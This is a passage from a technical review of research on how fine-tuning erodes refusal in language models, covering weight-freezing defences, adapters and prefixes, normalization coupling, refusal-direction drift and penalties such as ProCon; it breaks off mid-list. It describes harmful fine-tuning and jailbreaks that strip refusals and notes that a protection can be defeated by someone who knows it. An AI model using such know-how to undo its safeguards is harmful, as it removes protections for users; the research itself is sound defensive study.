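To show that location matters, Li and Kim compared their method with others that freeze chosen parts of a model, rather than with freezing an equally large random set. One was SafeLayer, which looks for a run of consecutive safety layers. Its developers recommend freezing layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, or 28.1% of the weights, during fine-tuning. They call this method safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) and report that it largely preserves refusal. Li and Kim fine-tuned the model on Alpaca and on GSM8K, once with those layers frozen and once with the same share of the model frozen according to their own ranking. For this comparison, they judged the model's replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe ones.

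| Frozen part of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unsafe on HEx-PHI after Alpaca | Unsafe on HEx-PHI after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| Layers 6 to 14 (28.1%) | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Top-ranked units (28.1%) | 8.2% | 10.3% |

With the amount frozen held constant, the choice of which weights to freeze made a difference of about 4 percentage points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 1.5 after GSM8K. This is modest evidence that the location of the frozen weights matters, since 1.5 points is five prompts out of 330. On AdvBench, the judges gave conflicting results on whether freezing layers 6 to 14 helped. After Alpaca, the ASR fell from 5.3% to 3.9% under keyword matching but rose from 2.7% to 3.5% under Llama Guard.

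Li and Kim also tested freezing the parameters selected by Zhao and colleagues' method, about 0.4% of the model. This barely changed the keyword attack success rate on AdvBench (5.2%, against 5.3% with nothing frozen). When they enlarged the selection to 6.3% of the model, the result on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on Alpaca was within one prompt of that from Li and Kim's own lighter freeze, though the lighter freeze did better on the other measures. The amount frozen appears to matter at least as much as the ranking used to select it.

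### Why the two freezing results differ

The two studies used the same model, drew their training data from the same collection and took their harmful prompts from the same list. Both report a keyword-matching score, so the scoring method cannot explain the gap between their results. The amount frozen cannot explain it either, because the largest freezes covered similar shares of the model, 67% and about 72%.

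The two studies' results differ even when no weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues' model answered 94% of the AdvBench requests after training on 100 examples, while Li and Kim's answered 5.3% after training on Alpaca. Wei and colleagues must have trained far more aggressively, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that optimization settings account for much of the damage from benign fine-tuning.

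The disagreement shrinks when we account for training strength. Li and Kim's stricter freeze prevented 63% of the rise in ASR. Wei and colleagues' largest freeze prevented 57% in their mildest condition, which used 10 examples, but 5% in their harshest. Freezing most of a model seems to slow the loss of refusal, but enough training overcomes this effect. Some of the drop to 5% may come from the measure, because an ASR near its maximum can hide differences in how close the model comes to refusing.

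How the frozen weights are grouped may also matter. Wei and colleagues ranked weights row by row, so even with 70% of the scored weights frozen, every neuron in the blocks could still change 30% of its incoming weights. Li and Kim froze complete channels, so the computation inside a protected channel stayed the same. A frozen channel is probably harder to disturb than a neuron with scattered frozen weights, but no one has compared the two under the same training.

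### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran freezing experiments with a matched control. They used six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama), two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. The training data were 5 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The experiments test whether someone can find the place where refusal breaks and protect it. They give little evidence about whether harmless tasks interfere with refusal, because training on harmful answers opposes refusal directly.

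After harmful training, the models almost never refused. Lee and colleagues first checked whether the hidden states still distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones. They trained linear probes on each original model, then applied them unchanged to the damaged version. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across six models, four depths and three training runs, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995. In 67 of the 72 cases, it beat that of a classifier that used only the words of the prompts, which scored about 0.84.

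Probes can still separate harmful from benign prompts in the damaged models, but this does not mean that anything specific to refusal is intact, because most of the separation comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained similar probes on three base models that had never had safety training, and these separated the prompts almost as well as probes on the safety-trained versions (0.91 to 0.94, against 0.95 to 0.98). The damaged models' hidden states had also drifted. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, but the scores as a whole had shifted relative to its original cut-off. At that cut-off, it was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the 72 cases.

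Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where refusal had broken down. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and replaced the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Patching at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, close to the original model's rate of 92% to 96%. Patching in hidden states from an unrelated benign prompt restored almost no refusals. The harmful training had also changed the layers above 15, but they still produced refusals when they received the original hidden state. One possible explanation is that the damage lay in the lower half of the model, in which case protecting that half would protect refusal.

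Lee and colleagues then repeated the harmful training on Llama with the first 18 of its 32 layers frozen. With 100 examples, refusal fell to between 0 and 1%, as it had when no layers were frozen. On the other five models, each frozen up to its own recovery depth, refusal ended at 4% or less. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the network instead. Refusal disappeared there too, except on two models, where it remained at 7% or less. Llama also lost its refusals when they trained its unfrozen weights directly, so the loss did not depend on using LoRA.

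They repeated the patching on the damaged, partly frozen models to see what had changed. In Llama, the layer at which the original hidden state restored refusal was now much higher in the network.

| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Depth at which patching restores refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0 to 23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or later |

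When layer 15 was free to change, the recovery depth stayed at or near it. Freezing that layer moved the recovery depth to about ten layers past the frozen boundary. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing, even though those layers were free to change. In these experiments the weights changed less in total than in unrestricted training, but each matrix that could change moved further.

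The jump was unusually large in Llama. In the other five models, the recovery depth ended two to nine layers above the frozen boundary. In some OLMo-2-7B and Yi runs, it was already just above the boundary before any freezing, so it moved little. The evidence that the damage moved is clearest in Llama, Tulu and OLMo-2-13B. Patching in the other direction also supports this. Inserting late hidden states from the partly frozen Llama into the original model reduced the original model's refusals to zero.

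That reverse test also produced a rare result for harmless data. For comparison, Lee and colleagues inserted hidden states from a Llama model trained on benign examples into the original model. Layer 31 is the last layer, so a state inserted there determines the output, and the original model reproduces the benign-trained model's replies. It refused 70% to 80% of the harmful prompts, so benign training alone had evidently reduced refusals.

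Patching located the damage from one training run, but refusal can also break elsewhere. Harmful training on the whole network did its decisive damage by layer 15, yet changes in the upper layers were enough to break refusal when training was prevented from causing that earlier damage. Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on editing facts in language models, where the layer that patching identifies as holding a fact is often not the best one to edit.

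They also tested the exact bands of layers that SafeLayer's developers had published for four models. After training on 100 harmful examples with those bands frozen, refusal fell from at least 93% to between 0 and 19%. They could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band higher up on any of the four models. This does not contradict Li and Kim's favourable result for SafeLayer, because Li and Kim used benign data and lost far less refusal to begin with.

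The location of the frozen layers affected what the models wrote, even though ordinary refusals had gone. With the lower layers frozen, Llama Guard rated 23% to 63% of OLMo-2-13B's replies unsafe, compared with about 90% or more in both the unrestricted and the matched runs. On Llama with LoRA, the difference was only a few points. Many of the additional safe replies were not refusals in the usual form. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, the partly frozen Llama repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical.

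Freezing the safety weights protected refusal when the fine-tuning data contained fewer harmful examples. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests refused, as a range over training runs. The last two rows are from fine-tuning on mixtures of 100 examples, most of them benign.

| Model and training data | Before | No layers frozen | Lower layers frozen | Same number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
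| Llama, 5 harmful | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 harmful | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu, 25 harmful | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen, 25 harmful | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi, 10 harmful | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |
| Llama, 5 harmful and 95 benign | 92–96% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| Llama, 15 harmful and 85 benign | 92–96% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |

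The results for Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tulu are the clearest evidence in these studies that which layers are frozen can matter, as well as how many. Yi is less informative because freezing the top layers worked almost as well. On Llama, the protection held at 10 harmful examples but was gone by 25.

The mixtures most resemble what might happen at a company that fine-tunes models for customers, where a few harmful examples could slip into a useful dataset. With 5% harmful data, the partly frozen Llama kept most of its refusals and still learned the task. It kept somewhat fewer than when it trained on five harmful examples alone, so the benign examples may have done some damage of their own. Lee and colleagues recommend freezing only for accidental contamination, because someone who knows how a protection works can choose training that defeats it.

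The position of the trainable layers mattered most when almost all the weights were frozen. When only the last layer could change, the two OLMo models still refused 66% to 96% of requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, more than when only the first layer could change. The other four models refused 13% or less.

### Adapters and prefixes

The most extreme form of freezing leaves every original weight, including S, unchanged and trains only added parts. Taken literally, the inference implies that refusal should then be completely safe.

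LoRA meets this condition only in a formal sense. For an original matrix W it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the layer then computes

output = Wx + s·BAx = (W + s·BA)x,

where x is the input and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. But their product BA is as large as W, and in general nearly all its entries are non-zero. The model behaves exactly as if training had changed almost every weight in W, including those in S. Developers often add the product into W after training, and the model's output stays the same apart from rounding.

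Prefix tuning leaves the matrices as they are in effect as well as on paper. It trains a set of extra vectors that each attention block reads as though they belonged to earlier tokens. With a prefix, the weighted average that one attention head computes becomes

output = (1 − λ)·(average over the real tokens) + λ·(average over the prefix),

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. No original weight changes, and nothing is added to any matrix. The later layers simply receive different hidden states. A third method, LLaMA-Adapter, also trains extra vectors for attention to read, with a gate that starts at zero so that their influence grows during training.

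Li and Kim reprint results for all three methods from the experiments that first showed benign fine-tuning eroding refusal. After training on Alpaca, the share of HEx-PHI prompts that drew replies rated most harmful from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3% to 25.2% with LoRA, 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with a prefix. Li and Kim found similar shares after training on Dolly: 27.2%, 27.9% and 26.5%.

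The prefix result is the strictest test of the inference. Training changed no original weights, so the overlap between changed weights and safety weights is exactly zero, whichever scoring method defines the safety weights. The model still began to give harmful replies to about a quarter of the prompts. The prefix is now part of the model and refusal depends on it too, which means that refusal always depended on both the safety weights and the inputs that reached them.

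All three methods did worse than full fine-tuning, which gave 16.1% after Alpaca. Li and Kim take this as evidence that their own method works because it protects the right units, and that limiting what training can change is not enough. The comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion. The original experiments used each method's recommended settings, so full fine-tuning had a learning rate one fifth of LoRA's and made about an eighth as many updates.

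In some other settings, LoRA erodes refusal less than full fine-tuning does. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4% of harmful prompts with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning, though the LoRA figure reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the gap may not be due to LoRA alone. LoRA left the original matrices fixed in both cases, so freezing them cannot explain why the model kept its refusals after 100 examples but lost many of them after 5,000.

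## Why changing one set of weights alters what another set does

Training a prefix leaves every original weight alone and still erodes refusal, so the explanation has to lie in how the parts of a model work together. Let R(θ) be the refusal loss, which is low when the model gives its trained refusals to harmful prompts. Suppose, as the inference requires, that benign fine-tuning makes a small update δ that changes only utility weights. The refusal loss then changes by

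R(θ + δ) − R(θ) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

Here g lists the slope of R with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, records how each slope changes as each weight changes. Since δ is zero for every safety weight, their slopes drop out of the sum. The slopes and curvatures for the utility weights remain, and holding the safety weights fixed does not make them zero. Refusal is safe from all such updates only if R does not depend on the utility weights, which disjoint rankings do not establish.

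### Small slopes and curvature

Slopes below the cut-off for the safety set can still add up. Suppose a billion utility weights each have a slope of 10⁻⁶, far below the cut-off, and fine-tuning moves each one by 10⁻⁴ in the direction that raises the loss R. R then rises by 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1, which cuts the probability of a given refusal by about a tenth. If the moves had random signs, most would cancel and R would typically change by only about 0.000003. The harm therefore depends on the moves lining up with the slopes. Task gradients are not random, so they can line up in a way that either weakens or improves refusal.

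After safety training the slopes may be close to zero, which leaves the curvature term. Springer and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the model's probabilities on the safety prompts already match the intended ones. The gradient term is then zero, and to second order the safety loss rises by ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. This quantity is never negative, so in this case no update can improve refusal and some make it worse. Curvature in the task loss can also turn later updates towards directions that refusal is sensitive to, even if the first steps avoid them.

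Scores for single weights are especially poor at detecting curvature that many weights share. Suppose a million weights feed one quantity, and the refusal loss rises by ½ × 10⁻⁵ times the square of their summed changes. Increasing one weight by 10⁻⁴ raises the loss by 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Adding up a million such effects predicts a rise of 0.00000005, but increasing all the weights together by 10⁻⁴ each raises the loss by 0.05, a million times as much.

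The scoring methods also estimate the effect of removing a weight, but a model can partly compensate for a removal. Before a block reads the hidden state, the model normalizes it by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. If removing an attention head makes the hidden state smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, on the tokens where the head mattered most. The estimate is noisy, but it implies that a removal test can understate a component's importance. Normalization can also weaken refusal, because if fine-tuning makes other parts of the hidden state larger, normalization shrinks the part that refusal relies on.

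### A worked example with two rows

A toy model takes an input x with two features and has a single weight matrix A, whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). It computes h = Ax, divides h by its root mean square, √((h₁² + h₂²)/2), and refuses if the second coordinate of the result exceeds 1. For its ordinary task, the model outputs h₁, the first coordinate before the division.

A harmful prompt, x = (0, 1), gives h = (0, 1), whose root mean square is 0.707. The refusal score is therefore 1/0.707 = 1.414, so the model refuses.

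Suppose we now fine-tune the model on two benign prompts. For (1, 0), the correct answer is 1, which the model already gives. For (1, 0.2), which carries a little of the second feature, the correct answer is 1.4. Only the first row of A affects these answers, so training changes only that row. Its second entry, a, has to rise from 0 to 2, because 1 + 0.2a = 1.4. On the harmful prompt, h becomes (a, 1) and the refusal score becomes √(2/(a² + 1)).

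| a | h on the harmful prompt | Root mean square | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.707 | 1.414 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.791 | 1.265 | Refuses |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Complies, just |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1.581 | 0.632 | Complies |

Training has destroyed refusal without changing the refusal rule or the second row. Freezing the second row would have made no difference.

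The usual measurements would not predict this damage. Before training, the Wanda score on the harmful prompt is zero for every weight except the second entry of the second row. On the benign prompts, the first entry of the first row scores highest. The top safety weight and the top utility weight are therefore in different rows. The entry that does the damage starts at zero, so both Wanda and SNIP give it a score of zero on either kind of prompt. For small a, the refusal score is about 1.414 − 0.707a². Its slope is zero at the start, so the first tiny change barely lowers it, and the harm comes entirely from curvature.

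Testing the model on benign prompts would not reveal the problem either. For the benign prompt (1, 0.2), the refusal score falls from 0.28 to 0.20, and the model answers in both cases. The harmful prompt contains five times as much of the second feature, so its first coordinate shifts by 2, compared with 0.4 for the benign prompt.

Normalization makes the refusal rule depend on both coordinates of h, although the rule is written in terms of the second alone. With two coordinates, the score exceeds 1 exactly when the second is larger than the first in absolute value, so refusal depended on the first row from the start.

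The interference here does not force a trade-off between refusal and task performance. Raising the second row's second entry from 1 to 3 brings the refusal score on the harmful prompt back up to 1.18, while the score on the benign prompt (1, 0.2) is 0.56 and the task answers stay correct. Freezing the second row would prevent this repair. Freezing safety weights can therefore prevent training from adjusting them to compensate for changes in other weights.

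### Where transformers couple their weights

All of a transformer's blocks write to the same hidden state, also called the residual stream, so their contributions cannot stay entirely separate. The hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be perpendicular to one another, but each of the model's 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons that write to it. Some neurons must therefore write partly along the same directions, even though they share no weights. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal about the inner workings of language models, discusses a likely consequence called interference weights. These are unintended links between components that communicate through the hidden state. Such a link can be strong even between components that never interact on ordinary data, and fine-tuning could in principle bring it into use.

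Normalization couples weights in full-sized models as well as in the two-row example. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but contribute little directly to the token scores, because they write almost entirely in directions that the final vocabulary matrix maps to nearly zero. To test for an indirect effect, they fixed each neuron at its average value, once letting the normalization scale change and once holding it constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six of the unusual neurons, it removed much of the effect that fixing the neuron had on the model's loss, and for some of them nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

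Removing normalization altogether gives the same result. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the original GPT-2 Medium with a version retrained to work without normalization. Knocking out the top three neurons of this kind lowered the entropy (uncertainty) of the original model's predictions by over 3%, but had no measurable effect in the version without normalization. A fine-tuned version that kept normalization still showed some effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain why the effect disappeared.

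These neurons mostly change how confident the model is and seldom which token it ranks first, so final-layer normalization alone is unlikely to remove a refusal. Normalization in earlier layers feeds non-linear neurons, and a weaker signal can fail to activate them, much as the score in the example drops below its threshold.

Attention couples weights through a different kind of normalization. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one, so giving more to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose there are only two tokens, a harmful word with a score of 2 and a neutral word with a score of 0. The harmful word gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88% of the attention. If fine-tuning raises the neutral word's score to 2, the harmful word's share falls to 50%, even though its own score has not changed.

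The same formula converts the final token scores into probabilities. If "I'm" has a score of 4, "Sure" has a score of 2, and every other token scores far lower, the reply begins with "I'm" 88% of the time. Raising the score for "Sure" to 5 reduces this to 27%. Training a model to begin its answers helpfully can therefore make refusal less likely without lowering the score of any refusal token.

Changing the weights in one layer can also alter what later layers do, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. If one layer multiplies a signal x by w and the next multiplies the result by v, the output is vwx, so halving w has the same effect on the output as halving v. Changing w also changes the slope of the output with respect to v, which is wx. A ranking of safety weights made before training may therefore be out of date afterwards, even for weights that training didn't change.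 Measurements are needed to show how far hidden states shift in practice.

### When separate weights would be enough

Training the utility weights could not affect refusal, however large the update, under either of two conditions. The first is that the trained weights' inputs are zero on harmful prompts. A changed weight multiplied by zero still gives zero, so the hidden states on those prompts stay the same. In the two-row example, this would hold if training changed only the first entry of the first row, which multiplies a feature that the harmful prompt lacks.

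The other condition is that no part of the refusal decision uses the output of the trained weights, either directly or through a shared normalization step or read-out. The example would meet this condition without the division by the root mean square. The second coordinate would then stay at 1 on the harmful prompt however a changed, and a rule with a threshold of 0.5 would still trigger refusal. A separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the language model also meets this condition, because fine-tuning the language model cannot change the classifier's outputs.

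Either condition makes all the terms in the expansion of R vanish, including the higher-order ones, but only if it holds throughout training and for every harmful prompt of interest. An ordinary transformer meets neither condition in full. Its matrices receive some input on almost every prompt, and it produces both refusals and answers using the same final normalization and vocabulary scores.

Partial separation may still reduce the damage. Some evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and training methods. With all three methods tested, models that represented the knowledge to be forgotten more separately from the rest lost less of the rest. This separation was in the models' hidden states,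 which an overlap figure for weights does not measure.

### A parallel from editing facts

Researchers who edit facts in language models once similarly assumed that they should change a fact by editing the layer that stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it already output correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They scrambled the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restored the original hidden states in a few layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, trying nine different layers.

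The layer where tracing located a fact did almost nothing to predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for this method, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The result also held for erasing a fact, where location might seem more useful. Across all the editing tasks and methods tested, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

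ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. If so, tracing can correctly locate a fact yet be a poor guide to where to edit it. The layer-freezing experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest something similar for refusal. The parallel is inexact because an editor aims to change a particular fact, while benign fine-tuning does not aim to change refusal.

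Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a weak test can make some parts of a model look more important than they are. They used linear probes to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads mostly did not. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to work as well as possible, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that matched fine-tuning across the whole model, none of which had scored well with the probes. Fine-tuning also trains its changes, so how a component responds to a simple edit is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do by changing it.

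The methods in these experiments might have located the wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) addressed this objection in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing in advance which weights could change as a model learned new facts. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10% of the MLP output vectors to change. They then made the models forget those facts by updating either the same vectors or an equally large set that included none of them. Across both models, four unlearning methods and two measures, they found no significant difference between the two choices. Updating vectors that had played no part in learning the facts suppressed them just as well.

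The location of the edited weights mattered more in studies that also tested whether forgetting lasted. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. Choosing the MLP layers that first add a fact to the hidden state worked better, and those edits held up more often when questions were multiple-choice or the model was retrained on some of the old facts.

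In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) confined invented personal details to known weights, with one set for the details to be forgotten and another for those to be kept. Standard unlearning methods largely failed to target the weights that held the details to be forgotten. Restricting updates to those weights removed the details well, preserved the others and, for email addresses, left the fewest that further training could recover. This method relied on more than separation, because its training objective also rewarded keeping the other details. The researchers also did not run the same objective on an equally large set of other weights, so their result does not contradict the one from Lee, Hwang and colleagues.

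Fine-tuning can also change which components a task relies on. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these components through training in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that they shifted considerably, more in attention than in MLP blocks. When they trained Mistral on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on a science quiz, updating only the 800 most important weight matrices worked better than updating everything, but updating 800 random ones worked about as well. Locating the components helped slightly more when the aim was to remove biological knowledge, which depends mostly on the more stable MLP blocks. For arithmetic, choosing what to update based on the components that mattered after training worked much better than using those that mattered before it, but finding them required running the training first.

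## Changed hidden states reaching unchanged refusal weights

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal without changing the weights that produce it. If training changes only the early and middle layers, a harmful prompt reaches the later refusal weights as a different hidden state than before. Safety training never fitted those weights to states like this one, so they may turn it into an answer instead of a refusal.

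A simple score shows how this could happen. Let h be the hidden state that a harmful prompt produces at some middle layer, and suppose the model refuses when

s(h) = w·h − b

is above zero, where w and b are fixed later weights. If fine-tuning moves the state from h to h + Δ, the score becomes s(h) + w·Δ. A prompt that used to score 2 still draws a refusal if w·Δ is −1, but not if it is −3. Movement perpendicular to w leaves the score alone, however large it is. Real later layers are not linear, so this is only a sketch, but it suggests that the direction in which hidden states drift matters at least as much as the distance.

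### Measuring drift

Nobody can read w directly off the weights of a language model, so researchers estimate a substitute from data. At each layer they average the hidden states of many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

r = mean of h(harmful) − mean of h(harmless).

Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction, r̂. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When they removed r̂ from the models' hidden states, the models began to answer those requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore causally influences refusal in the original models.

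The projection of a prompt's state on the original direction,

p(x) = r̂·h(x),

shows how strongly that prompt still activates it. To see whether the direction itself has moved, researchers estimate r again after fine-tuning and compare the two:

cos θ = (r_old · r_new) / (‖r_old‖ ‖r_new‖).

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not turned, and 0 means the new direction is perpendicular to the old. If refusal uses k directions, the columns of a matrix B₀ can hold k perpendicular unit vectors that span them before training, and B₁ the same for afterwards. Then

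subspace drift = 1 − (1/k)·‖B₀ᵀB₁‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ adds up the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The drift is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Hidden states can move away from a fixed direction without the direction turning. The model can also keep refusing when the direction does turn. The model in the table has two-dimensional hidden states and refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 1.

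| Change | Average harmless state | Average harmful state | Cosine of old and new directions | Harmful projection on old direction | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| All states shift together | (−1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Direction turns, projection falls | (0, 0) | (0.8, 1.8) | 0.41 | 0.8 | No |
| Direction turns, projection holds | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 2 | Yes |

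In the second row, the cosine is perfect but refusal is gone. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found something similar when it trained a model against a fixed probe for harmful completions. The average harmful completion crossed the probe's cut-off, although harmful and benign completions remained separable. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Lee and colleagues' probes on damaged models also still ranked prompts well, but the original cut-off no longer fit.

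The new direction is also hard to interpret. A safety-trained model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so r reflects differences in both the prompts and the responses. In a model that answers everything, the new direction reflects only the difference between the prompts. A low cosine may therefore result from lost refusal as much as cause it.

### How far states move and where they move

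Huang, Hu and Liu gave an early version of the drift account in *Vaccine* (2024), a study of fine-tuning on harmful data. They tracked how far the hidden states, which they call embeddings, moved from those of the original model. This drift began to increase at about step 1,000, and the model's loss on its safety data rose after about step 1,500. They proposed that the drift was the main reason the model became less safe.

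Their defence trains a model, before anyone fine-tunes it, to keep refusing when its hidden states shift a little. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the shift that the trainer adds to each attention block's output. It has the form

δ = ρ·g/‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to that output and ρ sets the size of the shift. This is roughly the worst shift of that size. Models trained this way drifted less under harmful fine-tuning and kept a lower safety loss. But any training that changes a model enough to break refusal will also move its hidden states, so the timing and the smaller drift could both be side effects.

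*Safety Anchor* (2026) tested whether the size of the drift determines the damage by training a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its hidden states could move from the original ones. The model still regained its harmful capabilities, with less drift than ordinary training on a benign task produced. This is evidence against using total distance to measure danger, but it is consistent with the formula above, in which a small movement along w can do more damage than a large one perpendicular to it.

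Coarse measures of hidden states can also miss changes that finer ones detect. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) passed hidden states through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each state as a small number of active features. Fine-tuning largely preserved the overall geometry of the states but substantially changed which features were active. A defence in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) limits weight updates and also penalises changes to the few sparse autoencoder features most predictive of refusal. On harmful prompts, hidden states drifted less in models trained with this defence than in models trained with other defences.

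### Holding the projection in place

If movement along the refusal direction causes the loss of refusal, preventing that movement should preserve refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested this on the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They trained each for ten epochs on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples, and re-estimated the refusal direction at several checkpoints.

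The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. In the LLaMA models, it turned further in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, though still strongly near the output.

Their method, ProCon (short for projection constraint), adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + α·Σ |z_now − z_start|.

z_start and z_now are the projections of a training token's hidden state onto the original refusal direction, before training and at the current step. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the reply. In one version, Du and colleagues applied a mild penalty throughout training. In the other, they applied a penalty about ten times as strong for some extra epochs at the start, then trained as usual without it.

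The table gives the ASR, measured by keyword matching and averaged over six tests. Two of the tests use plain harmful requests, and the other four wrap the requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, no penalty | ASR, mild penalty | ASR, strong early penalty | Task accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 41.6 / 66.0 / 66.2 / 66.4% |
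| LLaMA3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 73.6 / 76.6 / 76.4 / 77.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 63.4 / 75.0 / 74.8 / 75.6% |

The mild penalty prevented 59% of the rise in ASR in LLaMA2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in LLaMA3. The strong early penalty prevented between half and three quarters of the rise in every model. Both penalties kept the refusal direction closer to its original position. Task accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalties did not work by stopping the models from learning. A strong penalty throughout training reduced the ASR further but lowered task accuracy.

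This is better evidence of a causal link than a drift curve, because Du and colleagues intervened on the projection and refusal changed as the account predicts. Their intervention also compares well with the layer-freezing method SPPFT, which left the attack success rate at 47% on LLaMA2 and cut task accuracy to 59.6%.

The penalty acted on replies to benign training examples, so it only indirectly held the projection on harmful prompts in place. Du and colleagues also did not try an equally strong penalty on a random direction, so some of the protection might come from steadying the hidden states in general.

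Constraining only the last layer helped less than constraining all of them, leaving LLaMA2 with an ASR of 48% instead of 29%. Drift building up from layer to layer could explain this difference, but so could the fact that constraining every layer is a stronger restriction.

Du and colleagues attached LoRA adapters only to the attention matrices, so every MLP weight kept its original value. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that the MLP weights contributed most to refusal in the models it examined. If the same is true of LLaMA2, its ASR rose tenfold even though fine-tuning changed only the inputs to the weights most responsible for refusal, not the weights themselves. However, the trained attention blocks also write to the hidden state near the output, so the experiment does not rule out damage downstream of those weights.

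### Several refusal directions at once

Asif and Amiri, who developed *RefusalGuard*, tracked a set of four directions. They propose that fine-tuning damages refusal in three ways:

- Directional drift: harmful prompts activate the original refusal directions less strongly.
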